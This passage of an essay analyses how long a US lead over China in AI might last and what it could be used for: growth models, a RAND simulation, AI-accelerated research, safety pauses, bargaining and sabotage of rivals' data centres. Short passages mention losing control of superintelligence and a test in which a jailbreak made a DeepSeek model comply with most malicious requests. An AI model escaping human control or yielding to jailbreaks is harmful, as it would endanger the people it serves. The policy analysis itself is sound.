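When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Davidson argues that AI and robots able to do all human work would change this. A country could spend its output on building more AI workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then accelerate, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. He illustrates this with the formula:

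Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k sets the pace. If k = 0.02 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, they initially grow at 4 and 2 percent a year. After 20 years their sizes are 10 and 1.7, and after 24 years they are 50 and 1.9, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 26. A year later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe real growth only for a limited time. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

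Trade weakens the argument that a leading country can leave the others behind. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, and if the other 75 percent traded freely among themselves, they would together form a larger economy. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to leave the others behind. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25 percent can't grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the share to 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

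No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. Davidson imagines a case in which doing so temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He argues that if the economy is doubling every year or faster, the leader could recover soon and might accept the loss. The leader might also threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

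Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. If American companies had the best AI, they would earn the most by selling its services to places that already had factories and workers. German factories, for example, might build the new robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and he doesn't know whether it would succeed. If it did happen, he thinks the most likely way would be through a bloc of the United States and its allies that shut out authoritarian countries.

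This objection is strongest if the follower has capable AI of its own. Engineers without AI would probably not reverse-engineer a machine 100 times faster just because the leader had designed it 100 times faster. Engineers with AI only a few months behind the leader's might come much closer to that speedup.

Davidson also asks whether a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead when large-scale space industry became possible might claim most of the rest. It might then keep that advantage after others had caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of this energy.

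A single company is less likely to outgrow the world. Davidson supposes that one acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, then keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake it. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the company first used AI to make its AI much better.

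### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Davidson leaves open how strong copying will be. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND Corporation report, models how copying competes with forces that help the leader. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the leader's advantage reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

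The model tracks how far apart two economic blocs are in the quality of their AI, the extent to which they use it, and their hardware, such as chips and data centres. In some versions it also tracks a gap in other capital. All the gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once any temporary head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

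change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

A negative λx means that copying closes the technology gap. At −0.14, copying alone would halve the gap in about five years (ln 2 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 4.95). A negative λz closes the gap in use in the same way. The other two numbers measure effects that help the leader. β is how much use improves a bloc's AI, and ρ is how much improvements in that AI increase its use.

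If λx and λz are both negative, the gaps widen when:

β × ρ > λx × λz

If λx = −0.14 and λz = −0.20, their product is 0.028. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.028, so copying closes the gaps. When both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps widen, but eventually by only about 3 percent a year, which doubles them in about 21 years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling them turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. The leader can therefore be past the threshold for decades without becoming dominant.

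Sytsma identifies two other routes to a lasting lead. If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, λx becomes positive and the technology gap grows even without wider use. A leader short of hardware can also use its higher income to buy chips and data centres faster than the follower, and then learn more from using its AI. A chip shortage could therefore slow the leader at first but protect its lead later.

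Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the gap eventually closed. In the rest it kept growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Sytsma's choice of values explains much of this. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs should have had a positive value. About 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. The finding that half of all runs reached this gap therefore depends mainly on how often he assumed that AI progress would feed on itself. He presents the runs as an exploration of wide uncertainty, not a forecast.

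The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a rough estimate. Sytsma took it from work by Eth and Davidson, who suggest that fully automated AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. He used a speed-up of four and assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain to itself:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth of software progress, measured in natural logarithms. There is little evidence for the quarter. The formula also gives the yearly growth of the gap, whereas λx is that growth divided by the gap's present size. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, which means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. For the same yearly growth, λx is larger when the gap is smaller, and vice versa.

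The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably. It has only two blocs, so the follower cannot join an alliance. Its parameters stay constant over time, so copying never gets easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off at a large size.

He also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest measures, which slowed the leader's research and its supply of hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of runs with a negative λx but only 12 percent of those with a positive one. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without. A follower would usually have years to respond, but it would need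 to know early whether AI was speeding up its own development.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody has yet observed the three- to sixfold speed-up that Eth and Davidson describe, because people still do or direct much of AI research. Anthropic's own figures show AI doing more of the work. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

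OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still chose what to study. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

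These figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 percent estimate. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

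An outside test found a similar gap between doing the work and getting a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that judgement was still a bottleneck.

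How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the share of the work it does. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the old time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI takes time and people have to check its work, so the real speedup is probably smaller, unless AI also speeds up the tasks that people still lead.

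Model scores do not clearly show a speed-up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 from 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 15. AI may have helped maintain this pace as research became harder, but companies were also spending much more on compute, and the index cannot separate the two effects.

A speed-up widens the lead only if the follower does not share it. Suppose a leader whose research has become 1.35 times as fast is eight months ahead of a follower with no speed-up. After a year, the gap is about 12 months of progress at the old rate. If the follower's own models make its research 1.2 times as fast, the gap is about 10 months of progress, which the follower would still need about eight months to cover.

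Based on evidence from 2026, AI probably speeds up AI research somewhat, but not enough to make a lead of six to nine months grow quickly. That could change within a few years, because the speedup grows steeply as AI does more of the work. In the same calculation, automating half the work doubles the speed of research, and automating 80 percent makes it five times as fast.

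## What a lead in AI could be used for

People who want the United States to lead in AI have proposed using the lead to dominate rivals, make time for safety work, strike bargains and grow richer. A lead of six to nine months would be long enough for some of these purposes and far too short for others.

### Military and political dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that countries with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) will completely dominate those without it. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade.

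Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead in superintelligence could mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If progress were ten times as fast, a gap that size would open in two or three years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that even a few months might suffice if AI improved fast enough.

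Daniel Kokotajlo's 30-year comparison had the same weakness, because factories may not speed up as much as research. The coalition had spent many years building its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and training people to use them. It also bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disregard even those weapons.

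Aschenbrenner expects the leader in AI to gain a strategic monopoly. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, that mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. To show what defences can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. At that rate, three out of 300 nuclear missiles would get through. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States is unwilling to risk losing even one major city in a war with China. The leader would therefore need an almost perfect attack and defence, and would have to trust them without a full test. A rival that saw its deterrent weakening could also build more missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning, and neither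 requires advanced AI.

How soon a leader could field new capabilities depends largely on whether they have to be manufactured. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic says that a government could field a model's new abilities in targeting, hacking or coordinating drones "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It is much less plausible for anything that has to be manufactured. The United States took about two years to get its Atlas missile from first successful flight to service, and China took about six to get its J-20 fighter from prototype to service. AI might shorten these times, but nobody has shown by how much.

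Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months for more modest purposes than Aschenbrenner's. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and their advantage deters aggression. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

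Influence over rules is a more realistic goal than conquest, but Anthropic does not explain which rules an American lead of a year or two would persuade China to accept. The United States won few concessions during its four-year atomic monopoly, when its advantage was much easier to see. Unlike the bomb, a lead in AI would offer commercial rewards such as access to better models, so it might give more leverage over countries that want to buy them. China would be the hardest to persuade, since it has capable models of its own.

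### Time for safety work

A leader can also slow down and use its lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay during very rapid progress to make sure that people can still trust and control the new systems. A company could instead keep going but move much of its computing power from improving its models to safety research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this but a two-month lead would not.

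If the follower keeps to its old pace and the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its own, the leader can continue like this until the follower draws level, after:

longest slowdown = lead ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Lead | Complete stop | Half pace | Three-quarters pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
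| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Spreading a slowdown over a longer period does not gain a company more time. If a company with a six-month lead works at half pace for 12 months, it makes six months' worth of progress and so gains six months, the same as its lead.

The three-month row may be the most relevant for a single company, because American companies have usually overtaken one another within about three months. If one American company stops alone, another American company will probably overtake it long before a Chinese one catches up.

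A leader that pauses also has to leave a margin for error. If it believes it is nine months ahead but is only six, a nine-month pause leaves it three months behind. A follower that depends on distillation would slow down if the leader stopped releasing models, which would make the pause safer. But a follower might see the pause as an opportunity and work harder.

Faster progress makes the problem worse because it shortens a lead in calendar time. If research became four times as fast for both sides, the leader would need a 24-month lead at the old pace to fit in Aschenbrenner's six-month delay. Safety research might also become four times as fast, so that eight months' worth would take two months. But tests that have to run for a long time and government decisions would not speed up.

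In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI progress. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

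Amodei argued that pacing could provide "an extra year or two", more than any American company could gain alone. If all the American companies stopped together, they would have six to nine months before Chinese models caught up, or perhaps a month or two more counting their unreleased models. A full year would require China to slow down as well, or a longer American lead. If everyone worked at half pace for two years, they would make one year's worth of progress and gain a year without changing who is ahead. Each company would still be tempted to cheat, but it would have more reason to hold back if independent evaluators could confirm that its competitors were doing the same.

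Either side may have time for safety and not use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. It finds that a clear gap can be more dangerous than a close race, because a capable state that is behind a hostile rival may decide that cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

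A simplified version of their game shows why. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits. Losing costs it *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the more the two states dislike each other, and a disaster costs each side 1. If rushing gives the follower a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, it does better by rushing when:

*e* > *d* ÷ (*w* + *d*)

With a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, rushing is worthwhile if *e* is above 0.25. If the chance of winning drops to 5 percent, *e* has to be above 0.67. A follower that is far behind is therefore less dangerous than one that could still win.

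China is a capable follower, so this argument weakens the claim that a lead of under a year makes AI safer. The result depends on how hostile the two countries are and how much each believes it would lose, which nobody can measure. But Chinese developers already seem to take fewer precautions. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. If the leader pauses for too long, a less careful developer may overtake it.

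### Bargaining with a follower

A leader might also share some of its knowledge with a rival in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), an unpublished paper, models two states that can each do research on AI. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, but any of them could be the breakthrough that wins the race. Some experiments fail in ways that harm both states.

In one possible deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The leader is certain to get the breakthrough first, the follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

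Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is large and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In their worked example, both sides accept the deal only when the follower is two discoveries behind. At one behind, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

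The result depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will give up, but if they are worth too much, no gap is large enough to make it do so. Paying the follower to stop can also fail where sharing knowledge succeeds, because the leader pulls further ahead while it pays and eventually no longer needs to pay. A follower that foresees this will refuse the money.

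The result is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to offer China a deal only once it is clear that America will win. China would promise to respect safety rules and limits on dangerous technology, and in return would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. But by then the United States would have little reason to keep its promises, and China would know it. Anthropic also believes that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, but in Stafford and Trager's model that is true only under some conditions.

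Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these states could build a bomb within a decade, so the nuclear powers had a reason to bargain. But scholars disagree about whether states gave up weapons in exchange for this help, and security guarantees also mattered. The nuclear powers had also already won their race, while a deal on AI would require China to give up a race it might still win.

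A country can share knowledge with a rival, at least when that knowledge reduces an existing danger. Ding studied American decisions about whether to share complex nuclear safety and security technology. The United States shared it with Russia from 1994 to 2007 but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan from 1998 to 2003.

The model cannot show whether an eight-month lead is the right size for a deal, because it counts discoveries rather than months and its numbers are invented. It also has only two players, while an American government would have to bind several competing companies before it could promise anything. Its most useful lesson is that a longer lead can make an agreement harder to reach, a possibility that advocates of the longest possible lead seldom consider.

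### Economic power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. His argument is mainly about economic power, and it deals with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. He challenges the theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*).

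Ding bases this on three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise, he gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, and to the mechanics who could build and adapt it, than to the cotton mills that many histories emphasise. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its industry and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and the United States stayed ahead.

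Three cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as America's large domestic market. In a podcast from the research centre ECIPE (2025), Ding says he is asking only how technology helped Britain lead in productivity, if technology drove its rise.

Businesses usually take so long to adopt a new technology that a lead of several months makes little difference. The major firms in Mansfield's sample generally took more than ten years to start using an important new technique, and eight months is less than 7 percent of that. If a country gets a model eight months after the leader but its businesses need two years less to put it to use, they will be using it 16 months before the leader's businesses are.

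This supports Anthropic's fear that China could benefit more from slightly worse models. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that China is bad at spreading technology. If that remains true, American leaders have less reason to worry about a small gap in model quality and more reason to help ordinary American firms use the models they already have.

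AI might break the historical pattern if it can do the work needed to adopt it, such as rewriting a company's software and training its staff. A country that had such a system first would then also adopt AI faster. Some models in which leads grow rely on this kind of effect. In testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that his argument was about economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, a government needs only one skilled team to use a new hacking tool.

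### How long a lead must last, and who must believe in it

Some uses of a lead in AI work best if the rival does not know about the lead, while others work only if the rival is convinced that it exists. The estimates below assume that AI does not suddenly make factories and armies much faster.

| Use | Lead needed | Whether the rival must believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, or defending against it | Weeks to months | No, and surprise helps an attacker |
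| New weapons in large numbers | Years | Only if the leader wants to threaten rather than fight |
| Overcoming a nuclear deterrent | Years, if it is possible at all | Yes, if the leader wants the rival to give in without a war |
| Slowing down for safety | As long as the time gained | No |
| A knowledge-sharing deal | Depends on the stakes, and more is not always better | Yes |
| Economic power | Years of wider adoption | No |

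With its current lead, the United States could get a temporary advantage in hacking or pause AI development for some months, but it could not count on military dominance.

Convincing a rival that it is behind is difficult because even friendly outsiders disagree about the size of the lead by several months. A leader can demonstrate what its best model does, but this also shows the rival that the ability is possible. It could bluff, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, but that could frighten the rival into working harder. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that revealing rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk of disaster, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. So if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, both sides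 have more reason to take risks.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also the best reasons not to. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival government would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, because by assumption it could defeat any army. Even if the project succeeded, the few people controlling it would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

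The United States loses its lead if China can steal the results, but security that prevents theft gives China more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to print the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but the argument requires this order.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state does better by holding back when:

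10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But this result depends heavily on the score for racing while the rival holds back. If that score were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were above 10, racing would always be better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether winning the race would be good for the winner.

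Fear of a rival can also lead a government to accept a very large risk. In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20 percent chance China will build it. A government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as losing control would go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this reasoning with the Manhattan Project, where Arthur Compton is said to have set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

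Aschenbrenner replies that no agreement to hold back would last, because a state that secretly restarted its work could gain a decisive advantage within months. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar objection to a voluntary halt, since armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt and nobody has a reliable way to check for cheating. Katzke and Futerman believe that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would be separate from ordinary commercial AI. That is doubtful in 2026, when companies build their most capable models to sell them. Their argument is stronger against an all-out race than against trying to stay somewhat ahead, which they say need not involve a race to superintelligence.

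Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to keep any country from getting too far ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. A worried rival could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre for protection would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues think that governments aware of this would not try for a monopoly. They suggest remote data centres, inspections and clear warnings to keep the threats from turning into a war.

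Past cases give some reason to doubt that a government would bomb data centres in a country that could answer with nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States attacked neither country. Israel and the United States did bomb nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, but neither of those countries had nuclear weapons.

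Covert sabotage is more likely, but it may not achieve much. The saboteur has to know which training run matters and act before it is finished, which is difficult if progress comes from many small improvements spread across several companies. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran later enriched uranium on a large scale. An attack that delayed American developers by three months would reduce an eight-month lead to five, and China would have to attack again to reduce it further.
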